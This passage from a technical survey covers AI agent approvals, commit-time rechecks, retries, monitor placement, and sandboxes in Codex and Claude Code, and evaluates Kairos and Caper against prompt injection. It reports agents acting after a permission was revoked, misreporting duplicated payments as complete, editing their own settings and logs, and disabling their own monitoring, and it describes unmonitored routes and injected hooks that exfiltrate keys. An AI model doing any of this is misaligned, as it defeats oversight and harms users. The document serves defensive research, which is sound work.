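When the service also checked the approval, it refused all 12 of those publications, and it still allowed all 12 in runs where the approval stood. The refusals were expected, because the service was built to enforce that rule. The agents' responses are more informative, because they show that a refusal needn't end the work if the agent has a permitted alternative. In 11 of the 12 refused runs, the agent published to a separately approved test server, as its instructions allowed, and in the other it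 stopped.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard agent benchmark. In all 12 of their runs, four of the models made the change after the permission was withdrawn. The official scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Which facts should count as premises?

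A service can check only the premises that somebody has listed. The list can be long even for one approved command, because the command may run or read many other files.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, uses the term "authority set" for the files that an approved run is configured to read. Suppose a reviewer approves a deployment file that creates whatever cloud services a certain folder describes. Somebody then edits a file in that folder to give the new service wider permissions. The deployment file hasn't changed, so it still passes a digest check.

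Hossen examined 5,251 commits (saved changes) in 20 public software projects. 542 of the commits changed something in the authority set, and 296 of those (55%) left the approved file untouched. Three projects account for 203 of the 296, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 71%, so the share in other projects could be quite different. All of the changes were ordinary development, and Hossen didn't measure how many would have mattered to an approver.

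The simplest protection is to approve one snapshot of the whole project and run exactly that snapshot. This works for a single release such as build 7, but an "always allow" rule would lapse at the next commit, however trivial. An approval tied to the authority set would have lapsed on about one commit in ten. That rate seems acceptable for a deployment command, though perhaps not for a command a developer runs all day.

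Somebody still has to list the files, and in June 2026 Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do it. They computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 runs, and in 59 the set included every required file. But for one cloud deployment, 16 runs from the same starting point produced five different sets, and two of them left out all 42 files that described the cloud services, even though their records looked as valid as the rest.

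People found the job difficult too. When Hossen audited 30 draft sets, only 8 needed no changes, and 10 had to be dropped, mostly because the audit couldn't complete them. Hossen therefore recommends treating an agent's list as a proposal and checking it against a more dependable source, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs or a reviewed list kept with the project. A rule covering whole folders is simpler, but in two of the three multi-file projects tested with agents, a necessary file was outside the main folders.

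None of this would reveal the forgotten newsletter in the earlier example. The line that sends it had been in the publishing script for two years, so the script would match its approved digest. The approver needs to know what the script does as well as whether it has changed.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, try to predict a command's effects before asking for approval. Their method examines the scripts and settings the command will use and adds broad labels such as "file" or "network" to the approval record. In a test on 17 workflows, the records omitted 10 effects without the labels and 3 with them.

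The drawback is more interruptions. The policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including nine in which the command did nothing beyond what its name implied. A stricter rule reduced the requests to seven but did not require approval in two of the seven cases where the basic record was incomplete. The labels are also too broad to reveal the newsletter, because a script that copies files to a server would carry the "network" label anyway.

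Some premises lie outside the project, and a digest may not help with them. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that orders supplies relying on a vendor's certificate. If the issuer revokes the certificate, the agent's copy stays byte-for-byte identical, so its digest still matches. The system has to check that the certificate is still valid and keep its status from changing until the order is final. He and Yu's prototype did this for database records, evidence, policy and permissions, and it added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit. Doing this for a certificate also requires the issuer's cooperation, because only the issuer can keep its status from changing.

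Santos-Grueiro's guarantee explicitly excludes facts that the policy omits, so those facts have no protection. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Shu's mechanism checks the action, permissions, policy and approval again at the commit point. When such facts changed after approval, it blocked all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Checking only at approval time let every invalid action through.

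On a broader set of 2,560 attacks from other researchers, the same mechanism let through 25% of the invalid effects. That set included facts the mechanism didn't track, such as where data came from. Shu's reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's method let through 44.5%, although Santos-Grueiro points out that the reconstruction used a different policy.

The list of premises should probably start with the facts that would have changed the approver's mind, because making everything a premise doesn't solve the problem. In one of the LangChain tests, each approval depended on the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read led to three or four refusals per model. In another, every model asked for two changes to the same ticket at once, and the first change invalidated the approval of the second.

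### When nobody knows whether the effect happened

Suppose a user approves a single payment to a supplier, the agent sends it, and the connection drops before the agent gets an answer. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities. The payment may have failed before it started, it may still be in progress, or it may have gone through without yet showing up in the records. Sending it again is right in the first case but pays the supplier twice in the other two.

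It seems sensible to look for the payment before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this can't always work. Suppose that whenever a request has really been lost, the agent notices that nothing has happened and sends it again within T seconds of the timeout. Suppose also that new payments take λ seconds to appear in the records. If the original payment goes through δ seconds after the timeout, with

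δ > T + λ

then everything the agent sees before it resends is the same as if the request had been lost. It therefore resends, and the supplier receives two payments. An agent that never resends avoids this, but it also fails to pay whenever the first request really was lost.

Li measured the problem in simulated services. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply had gone missing, because they usually checked first, but in 56% when the request was still in progress. Across the study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicated action, so their reports usually wouldn't alert anyone.

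Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is known. When late requests always took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of runs. When they took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84%.

A better fix is an idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the sender can safely try again. When every service accepted these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. The harness, not the agent, should therefore create the key and reuse it for every retry.

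An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat the same request, but it doesn't show what happened to the first one or whether the user's approval can be used for a replacement. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested an agent system that crashed just after making a change. When the system suppressed duplicates but couldn't query the target about what had happened, all 100 cases stayed unresolved. The full system, which did query the target, handled about one-seventh as many actions in the same time as a version with no safeguards.

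Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, give a strict rule for the approval itself. While the outcome is unknown, the approval stays spent, so the agent can't use it for a replacement payment. The system first asks the provider what happened. It makes the approval available again, or transfers it to exactly one replacement, only after two things have happened:

- The provider has confirmed that the first request had no effect.
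- The provider has blocked that request, so that it can't take effect later.

The second condition matters because a payment may appear minutes after a check finds none. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes another system that still counts the allowance as used after a response is lost, although much of its recovery process has not been built yet.

Tong and colleagues tested the rule's requirements on the test version of Stripe, a payment service. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled an existing payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. In 30 more, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials didn't show what happens when the payment goes through first. Ten trials with Resend, an email service, also produced no duplicates, but Resend only protects against them for the 24 hours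 it stores each key.

AID-Guard is slow. In an unoptimized prototype, a typical action took 6.8 seconds instead of 2.9, and confirming that a request had no effect took 14.5 seconds on average. Agents also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. With one model, they completed 20 of 48 instead of 41. Most of that loss came from a separate requirement that every call match a list approved in advance, rather than from the recovery rule.

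Many providers may not offer a way to permanently block an earlier request. In that case, AID-Guard keeps the approval marked as used, and someone has to find out what happened, perhaps by phoning the supplier. If the payment can't wait, the user can approve a second one, but the screen should display a warning that the first may still go through.

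## Where must a monitor stand to see every effect?

Binding an approval to a call and rechecking it at the commit point protect only the routes where those checks run. Suppose the company publishes build 7 through a gateway that does both, but an old deployment script on the developer's machine still contains the production server's password. If the agent runs that script, the website changes without the gateway receiving a call. The agent could do this without hostile intent, for example because the project's notes recommend the script.

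A designer can put a monitor in the model's prompt, in the harness at each tool, in a proxy between the agent and its tools, at the boundary of the operating system or virtual machine, or at the service that receives the request.

| Position | What it sees | What it knows of the action's meaning | What it misses | What would make its mediation complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | The user's request, as far as the model understands it | Every action, because nothing invokes the rule when a tool runs | Nothing, since the model can always produce another call |
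| Harness, at each tool | The name and arguments of each call | A lot for a specialized tool, little for a shell command | Whatever a tool does once it has started | Every tool has the check, and no tool can start an unchecked program |
| Proxy | Calls to the tools behind it, and their results | The tool, its arguments and sometimes the origin of the data | Built-in tools, the shell, and what a tool does after receiving the call | The agent has no other connection to those tools |
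| Operating system or virtual machine | Files, programs and network connections | Which program used which file or address | The purpose, and what a remote service does with a request | Isolation leaves the agent no other channel |
| Receiving service | The request that arrives | The service's own records, such as who owns a ticket | The user's reasons, and effects on other services | Every way of causing the effect needs a permission that the service checks |

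The conditions in the last column depend on the whole installation, so a designer can't meet them by improving the monitor alone. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if isolation leaves the agent no other way to act. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) makes a similar distinction for services. A specification can require a valid permission for every request that passes through the gate, but whether every path to the effect passes through the gate depends on each company's spare credentials, administrative interfaces and alternative tools.

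The monitor also has to act in time to stop an effect. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI monitors requests asynchronously, so an action may already be complete when a problem is identified. Such monitoring can stop the agent from continuing, but it can't prevent the effect of a completed action.

### Meaning or coverage

When the agent publishes build 7, a monitor in the harness receives a call to `publish_build` with a folder, a server and the setting `update_database: true`. It can easily enforce a rule such as "no database updates without a second approval". At the operating-system boundary, the same action appears as a program that reads several hundred files and sends encrypted data to the production server. A monitor there would have to guess whether the action includes a database update, because nothing visible at that level identifies one.

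By contrast, the call doesn't mention the forgotten newsletter, but if the script sends the emails itself, a connection to a mail server appears at the system boundary.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this mismatch a semantic gap, in which people express a policy at one level and the system has to enforce it at another. Ordinary computers handle this by dividing enforcement among layers. An operating system can limit which files a web browser writes, but only the browser can match each cookie to the website that should receive it. Agents lack such settled layers because they turn a broad request directly into low-level actions.

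How much a tool call reveals also depends on the tool. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file that was copied from a server on a given list and hasn't been rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, a monitor can follow each file by name. If it has only a general shell tool, each event is a string of commands, and the monitor can only approximate the rule. Specialized tools therefore make monitoring easier, but less so if the agent can still use the shell.

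A proxy can follow data across several tools. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes one called ARM, which sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. ARM records where each result came from and which later calls used it, so it can block an email whose text derives from an untrusted web page. Chinaei claims complete mediation, meaning that ARM checks every tool call, on the assumption that ARM is the only connection between the agent and its tools. A coding agent with a built-in shell doesn't meet that assumption, because its shell commands don't pass through the proxy.

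Moving the monitor to the system boundary removes this dependence on particular tools. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026), for example, covers every input and output because the surrounding isolation leaves the agent no other channel. But most system controls, as *ActPlane* (2026) points out, restrict resources instead of actions and require somebody to write the rules beforehand. They also return errors that confuse agents, because an agent that receives only "Operation not permitted" can't tell whether it has reached a deliberate limit or a broken installation.

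Companies already combine the two views when they investigate incidents. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how security software on a computer flags suspicious activity, and investigators then use the agent's logs to help explain what the user and the agent were trying to do. To prevent an incident, a monitor needs both kinds of information before the action finishes.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes that, before a tool starts, a monitor examine the request, the agent's identity and the origin of its inputs, then draw up a list of permitted operations. The kernel enforces that list on the tool and on every program the tool starts. For the publishing script, the list might allow access to the build folder and the production server. If the script tried to contact a mail server, the kernel would block the connection. But if the production server itself sends the newsletter after each release,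 the emails would still go out, even though the script performed only permitted operations.

For browser agents, a monitor placed between the screen and the operating system may be a useful compromise. Rashidi describes a design that monitors web requests, and argues that any change to a website's data must eventually reach the site through one. A request to buy a ticket may contain the price and the account, whereas a click contains only a position on the screen.

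We don't yet know which position gives the most protection for the overhead it adds. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation with access control on the same benchmark.

### Agents check their tools one at a time

Li and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of agents with operating systems is the fullest survey of what existing agents lack. They took 116 mechanisms, such as file permissions, memory limits and system clocks, from standard textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents. Starting from the textbooks let them notice protections that nobody had proposed for agents.

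Only 11 mechanisms had carried over intact. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route bypassed. Fourteen worked differently enough that the usual reasoning no longer applied, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, including separate privilege levels, resource limits, and transactions that can undo a half-finished job.

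The count is a rough guide, because a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary. The researchers judged 84 of the mechanisms by analysing documentation and design, and for these "missing" means that they found no counterpart. They tested another 25 on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched their analysis for 16, refined it for seven and changed the verdict for two, both from "missing" to "present but weakly protected".

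In some tests, the researchers replaced the model with a fixed script of tool calls, which showed what the harness would block whatever a model did. They found that access checks were generally built into individual tools rather than applied to the whole process. Neither the web-fetching tool's address check nor the file tool's write limit applied to shell commands. In its ordinary modes, however, Codex confined shell commands with a sandbox enforced by the kernel.

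Delegating work didn't narrow an agent's authority either. In all 45 runs, an agent started by another agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

Li and colleagues rate defences by how well they meet Anderson's requirements, and they give hooks full marks for constant invocation. Hooks are small programs that the harness runs before a tool call. Their own experiments suggest that this rating holds only for the path a hook covers.

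### Counting the routes

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system in which agents run inside a sandbox and a gateway in the kernel checks their tool calls. To measure completeness, Son used a test program that listed the routes from an agent to the rest of the system and recorded how the gateway handled each one.

| Kind of route | Total | Checked | Only reads information | Touches nothing protected | Unchecked |
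|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the sandbox offers | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The gateway checks 43 of the 59 routes, or 73%. Son argues that ten of the other 16 need no verdict, since five only read information such as the catalogue of tools and five reach no protected resource. Without those ten, the share is 43 of 49, or 88%. The remaining six are real gaps. They are system calls such as `put`, `kv_set` and `send_msg`, which appear from their names to store data and send messages. Son plans to cover them in a later version.

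Neither percentage is a good measure of safety, because one unchecked route may be enough to cause the effect that the other checks were meant to prevent. The list itself is more valuable, because a designer can see what remains to be fixed and a reader can dispute individual entries. For instance, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle covers every access, including reads, so the five read-only routes are harmless only as long as they reveal nothing sensitive.

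An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths. Son withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test, and the new figure is less impressive but much easier to check.

Son could make such a list because the sandbox gives agents a fixed set of functions, and the system refuses to load any program that uses others. On a normal laptop with a shell, every installed program is a possible route, so a list of tools can never be complete. Son's list leaves out asynchronous routes, and the argument depends on the kernel and compiler that confine the agent having no exploitable faults.

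Full coverage wouldn't guarantee good decisions. In a test with 101 tool calls that Son had labelled, the gateway blocked 30 of 37 dangerous calls and 9 of 64 harmless ones. When Son removed the language model that judges each call's intent, the remaining rules caught only 10 of the dangerous calls. The other checks take 11.3 microseconds together, but the model takes about 358 milliseconds per call and handles one call at a time, which limits the system to roughly three calls a second. Son leaves out time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) faults, which remain possible when several programs run at once.

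The trusted computing base is large, too. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and the gateway also relies on a neural network. The kernel alone is probably bigger than the operating system that Anderson judged too large to examine completely. ARM has only 910 lines, but it depends on the operating system underneath it and on isolation it doesn't provide.

Designers who can't build an operating system have weaker ways to look for gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a tool that searches an agent's source code for direct calls to functions with outside effects. The tool misses calls that the agent's code selects only while running, as well as calls inside other people's libraries, so it helps mainly against accidents. For stronger protection, the same design blocks network access at a lower level. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists routes that designers easily forget, including retries, alternative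 credentials, background workers and programs started from a shell. It recommends that designers exclude any uncovered route from their claims of coverage.

Starting from the effect and working backwards is probably easiest. For build 7, the company would list every account, password and administrative page that allows changes to the production server. This would reveal the old deployment script even if no agent had ever used it.

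### How vendors combine sandboxes and prompts

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox determines what commands can technically do, and its approval policy determines when it has to ask. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. The automatic reviewer, if the user turns it on, judges only actions that already need approval. OpenAI uses a separate agent for this review because the main agent is under pressure from its task to treat the sandbox boundary as another obstacle.

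This division spares people many prompts, but it leaves mistakes inside the boundary unreviewed. It also relies on labels for some connected apps. Codex always asks before calling a tool labeled as destructive, but the tool's developer supplies that label, so the decision depends on another declaration.

In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default and covers a smaller part of the agent. Anthropic's documentation says it confines shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file and web tools run outside it under permission rules, and local tool servers and hooks run outside it with the user's full access. To put all of them inside a single boundary, the user has to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandboxing program. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* therefore says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

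Permission rules judge a command's text before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox during the run. The sandbox therefore holds, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". In the notation from Wang's draft, the effects of an approved call should stay within Perm(c), the effects that the approval permits. A sandbox ensures something looser about the effects on the user's machine,

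E(c, σ) ⊆ B

where B is everything allowed inside the boundary. B is normally much larger than Perm(c), but the operating system enforces it without having to understand the command.

The difference determines which of the earlier faults a sandbox can stop. A sandbox wouldn't have stopped the hook in Wang's experiment, because sandboxes for coding normally allow changes to a project's own files. It would stop the publishing script from contacting a mail server, unless someone had allowed that address.

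Claude Code's auto mode brings B somewhat closer to the approved action. The agent lists the network addresses that a command needs, the classifier reviews them with the command, and the approved addresses open for that command only. A publishing command could reach the production server without giving the next command the same access. The built-in proxy normally allows or blocks traffic by address and doesn't read encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a new website from a database update sent to the same server.

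Some default settings favour convenience. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the user has chosen otherwise. After a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, which seems sensible wherever the sandbox is meant to be a firm limit. But some ordinary programs, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox, so somebody has to decide which exceptions to allow.

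### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A monitor that covers every route still fails if the agent can change the monitor's rules or switch it off. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI found two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents could edit their own settings files when the user had switched off permission checks. One of them could also do this in a mode that accepts file edits automatically. The tests did not show that the agents then followed the altered settings.

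Both vendors now protect some of these files at the system level. Codex makes its settings folder in the project and the folder that holds the project's saved history read-only. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to its settings, its hooks and other files it loads code from. A user can't exempt one of these files without turning off file isolation altogether. Hooks need the same protection as written rules, because a command that could add a hook could make the harness later run something outside the sandbox.

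The agent's records also need protection. In the tests by Li and colleagues, two of the three agents could rewrite the transcript of their own session, and all three reloaded a saved session without checking it for changes. Codex's automatic reviewer stored its verdict in a file that the agent could write to. Claude Code's and Codex's reviewers did handle breakdowns safely. When the researchers gave them faulty or missing replies from the underlying model, both retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action in every case.

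ARM makes changes to its log detectable by linking the records. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record and H is a hash function. Altering an old record changes every later hash. But somebody who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate all the hashes, so the latest one needs to be stored where the agent can't write. Sending each record to a separate machine as it's created is simpler and also preserves the contents. Codex can export its logs this way, although the feature is off by default.

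A monitor that enforces expiry times also needs a trustworthy clock. In all 30 runs where a note gave a false date, the three agents ignored it because they checked the computer's clock. But in all 15 runs where a tool gave a false time, they accepted it. A gateway should therefore use its own clock to decide whether the release manager's approval has expired.

Credentials deserve the most attention, because an agent that holds one can use it on any route that accepts it. Codex's cloud version provides secrets while it sets up the agent's environment and removes them before the agent starts. On a user's own machine, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most files, including those that store passwords, unless the user lists them as protected.

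Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder instead of the real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real credential into requests to approved addresses, so it has to decrypt the traffic. The command can't reveal the credential because it never receives it, but it can still do anything at those addresses that the credential permits.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a stricter arrangement for code stored on GitHub. The agent has a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, including whether the agent is sending changes to the configured branch, and only then attaches the real credential.

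The same approach would close the route through the old deployment script. The company would change the production server's password and give the new one only to the gateway. The script would then fail whether the agent ran it through a file tool, a shell or a background job, because the server would reject the old password. AID-Guard also relies on the receiving service when it has a payment provider block an earlier request. The server still can't check whether the release manager approved build 7, so it has to rely on the gateway, where the call's meaning is still available.

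## Can effects be held back until their consequences are visible?

Even a monitor that covers every route may have to decide before an action's consequences are visible. Suppose an agent is preparing a code project for a developer and follows a setup guide from the web. The guide tells it to add a commit hook, a script that git runs before each commit. Many projects use hooks to tidy their code, so a monitor that refused every hook would block a lot of legitimate work. But a hook can also send private files to a stranger, and this may become clear only when the hook runs. Reading the script first may not reveal it, because even a short script can start other programs whose behaviour doesn't appear in its text.

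### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program one step at a time and stop it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors both work this way. One example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program when it tries to send a message.

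This policy never requires knowledge of the future, because once a forbidden message has gone out, no later step can put things right. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. Let P(τ) be true when τ, the run so far, is acceptable, and write τσ for the same run continued by further steps σ. Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce P only if

¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ

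where ¬ means "not". In other words, an unacceptable run must stay unacceptable whatever happens next. If the monitor let the program reach an unacceptable point in the hope that a later step would make up for it, the program might stop before taking that step.

A developer might sensibly accept a new hook only after it has run once without doing anything forbidden, but this policy breaks the condition. Just after the agent writes the hook, the run is unacceptable, although one harmless trial would make it acceptable. Schneider's monitor can't wait for that trial. It can instead enforce a stricter policy that still blocks every violation, such as allowing no new hooks, but this also forbids some harmless runs and, in the extreme case, all of them. Many harnesses return an error and let the agent try something else, but according to Schneider this doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

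### Holding actions and releasing them later

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) also lets the monitor suppress an action without stopping the program and insert an action later. In the paper's example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. If a customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment until the customer takes the right number of apples, then releases both actions together. If a customer takes apples and doesn't pay immediately, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

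A monitor that can hold back a program's actions and release them later can enforce any policy that a computer can check on a single run, provided the program eventually stops. The monitor holds every action until the run so far satisfies the policy, then releases the held actions. All the actions of a program that follows the policy eventually take effect, in their original order. If a program breaks the policy, only the longest beginning of its run that satisfies the policy takes effect.

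The monitor's extra power depends on being allowed to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues also prove that if the monitor must let each acceptable action through before it looks at the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, then suppressing and inserting actions adds no power, and the monitor can again enforce only safety properties.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to programs that may run forever. Holding actions back works if every acceptable endless run keeps reaching points where the run so far is acceptable, because the monitor can release the held actions there. It fails for an ordinary rule like "close every file you open" if the program always opens the next file before closing the previous one. Some file is then always open, so the monitor holds the program's actions forever.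 A long-running agent that always has something unfinished could cause the same problem.

The theory also assumes that the monitor can pretend an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for a real reply. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) therefore requires every action to return a result, and finds that monitors can still enforce all safety policies and some others.

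### How Kairos puts off the decision

In *Kairos*, an October 2026 paper, Hempel, Loose and colleagues apply this idea to agents. Their monitor, also called Kairos, stands at the boundary of a small virtual machine that contains the whole agent, including its tools and any scripts it writes. If the isolation leaves no other way out and the monitor works correctly, the design provides three guarantees:

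- Every effect that leaves the machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside the machine observes an effect that the monitor refused.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, but they don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. They also count traffic to the company that runs the agent's model as internal, which assumes that the company doesn't collude with an attacker.

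A written policy decides most effects without a language model. It refuses an effect if an explicit rule forbids it. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as its destination or the command it runs, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else. For example, Kairos immediately releases a request carrying public data if the address came from the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email.

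How Kairos treats a deferred effect depends on whether it can keep the agent working in the meantime.

| Deferred effect | What Kairos does | What the agent experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a project file | Makes the change in a separate layer, leaving the real project alone | The file appears changed |
| A request that changes something elsewhere | Stalls the request at a proxy | A stand-in reply |
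| A request whose answer the agent needs | Obtains a decision before sending it | A wait |

The agent then carries on as if a held effect had happened, which engineers call speculative execution. Its next steps may build on that effect, so Kairos groups them with it and keeps or discards the whole group. It must make that decision before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine, or when the task ends, whichever comes first. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, so it must decide on the first before holding a second effect.

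The paper's example uses a hook like the one above.

1. The agent reads a setup guide that an attacker wrote, and adds the hook that the guide describes.
2. No rule forbids hooks, but the policy can't trace this one to a trusted source. Kairos defers the write, so the hook exists only in the separate layer.
3. The agent continues and saves its work in git, which runs the hook.
4. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, and the policy refuses.
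5. Kairos now has evidence about the hook and discards it. The user's real project never contained it.

Had the hook only tidied the code, the same trial would have been a reason to keep it.

A decision oracle makes the final choice about deferred effects. It can be a person, another policy program or, as in the experiments, a separate language model without tools. The oracle sees the user's task, the policy, the agent's earlier effects, and the origin of each value in question. Hempel and colleagues describe each origin in words, for example by naming the file that supplied the value, because they found that models treat a label like "untrusted" as a verdict.

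The oracle reads untrusted text, so it can be misled, and the design limits the damage. An effect leaves the machine only if

policy = release, or (policy = defer and oracle = release)

The oracle therefore can't overturn a refusal, and Kairos treats a reply it can't interpret as a refusal. An operator can use explicit rules to prevent the oracle from approving the worst actions.

### How well the decisions work

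Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which the agent read material containing an injected instruction. They compared it with several defences, including CaMeL, which generates a program from the user's request and runs it under rules about data flow, and Progent, which limits tool calls with a policy that a model derives from the task. The results below are for GPT-4.1 as the agent.

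| Defence | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Of these defences, Kairos best balances blocking injections with completing tasks, unless a successful injection is much worse than an unfinished task. CaMeL stopped nearly all injections, whereas 7.9% still succeeded against Kairos in the travel tasks. Each configuration ran only once, so Kairos's small gain over the undefended agent on ordinary tasks may be due to chance.

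In a strict setting, Kairos refused everything that it would otherwise have deferred, much as a monitor of Schneider's kind would. Injections succeeded about as often as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks because Kairos also blocked legitimate actions that it couldn't verify.

This comparison removes both the waiting and the oracle, so it can't isolate the benefit of waiting. An oracle that judged each doubtful effect immediately, without seeing what happened next, might have kept many of the same tasks from failing. In the runs without an attack, the oracle approved all but one of the effects it considered, so later evidence may rarely have changed its decision.

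The benchmark can't settle this because its tools are simulated. A simulated email is an object in the program's memory, so the tests involved no machine boundary. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for Kairos to judge. The events included the tool's name and arguments, which wouldn't be visible at a real boundary. The scores therefore measure the decision procedure, not the virtual machine or its three guarantees. The researchers also note that no existing benchmark builds an attack from steps that each look legitimate, as the hook example does.

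Kairos did less well on AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to plan as it discovers new information. It cut successful injections from 37.8% to 1.7% and made little difference to tasks without an attack. But under attack, the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for an undefended agent. The loss grew with the number of held effects. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62% of it.

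In a third test, another model rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Injections succeeded in 8.8% of cases with the defence, 52.4% with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. Those that got past the defence involved tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. The rewriting model received only a report of whether it had succeeded, so an attacker with more information would probably succeed more often.

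Kairos adds modest overhead. On the real file and network channels, it added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. Calls to the oracle increased the number of tokens, the units of text that models process, by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

### Running the command before approving it

*Shall We Approve?*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to one shell command at a time. They point out that `make clean && make`, a routine command for rebuilding a project, may delete old build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads.

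Their system, Caper, keeps the agent's project in a container, an isolated environment on the same computer, and handles each command as follows.

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a report of at most 8 kilobytes. This lists lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and any reading of stored passwords, and names the program responsible for each.
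4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In the notation from Wang's draft, an ordinary approver judges the call c, while Caper's approver judges a summary of E(c, σ), the effects of that call in the machine's actual state. Caper also keeps the result of the trial instead of running the command again, so the effects it commits inside the container are the ones the approver judged. This removes the time-of-check to time-of-use fault for that command.

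Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 shell tasks in which carrying out a request carelessly causes harm, such as leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext extends tasks from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It has 102 dangerous tasks, each of which asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

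| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | Not applicable |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

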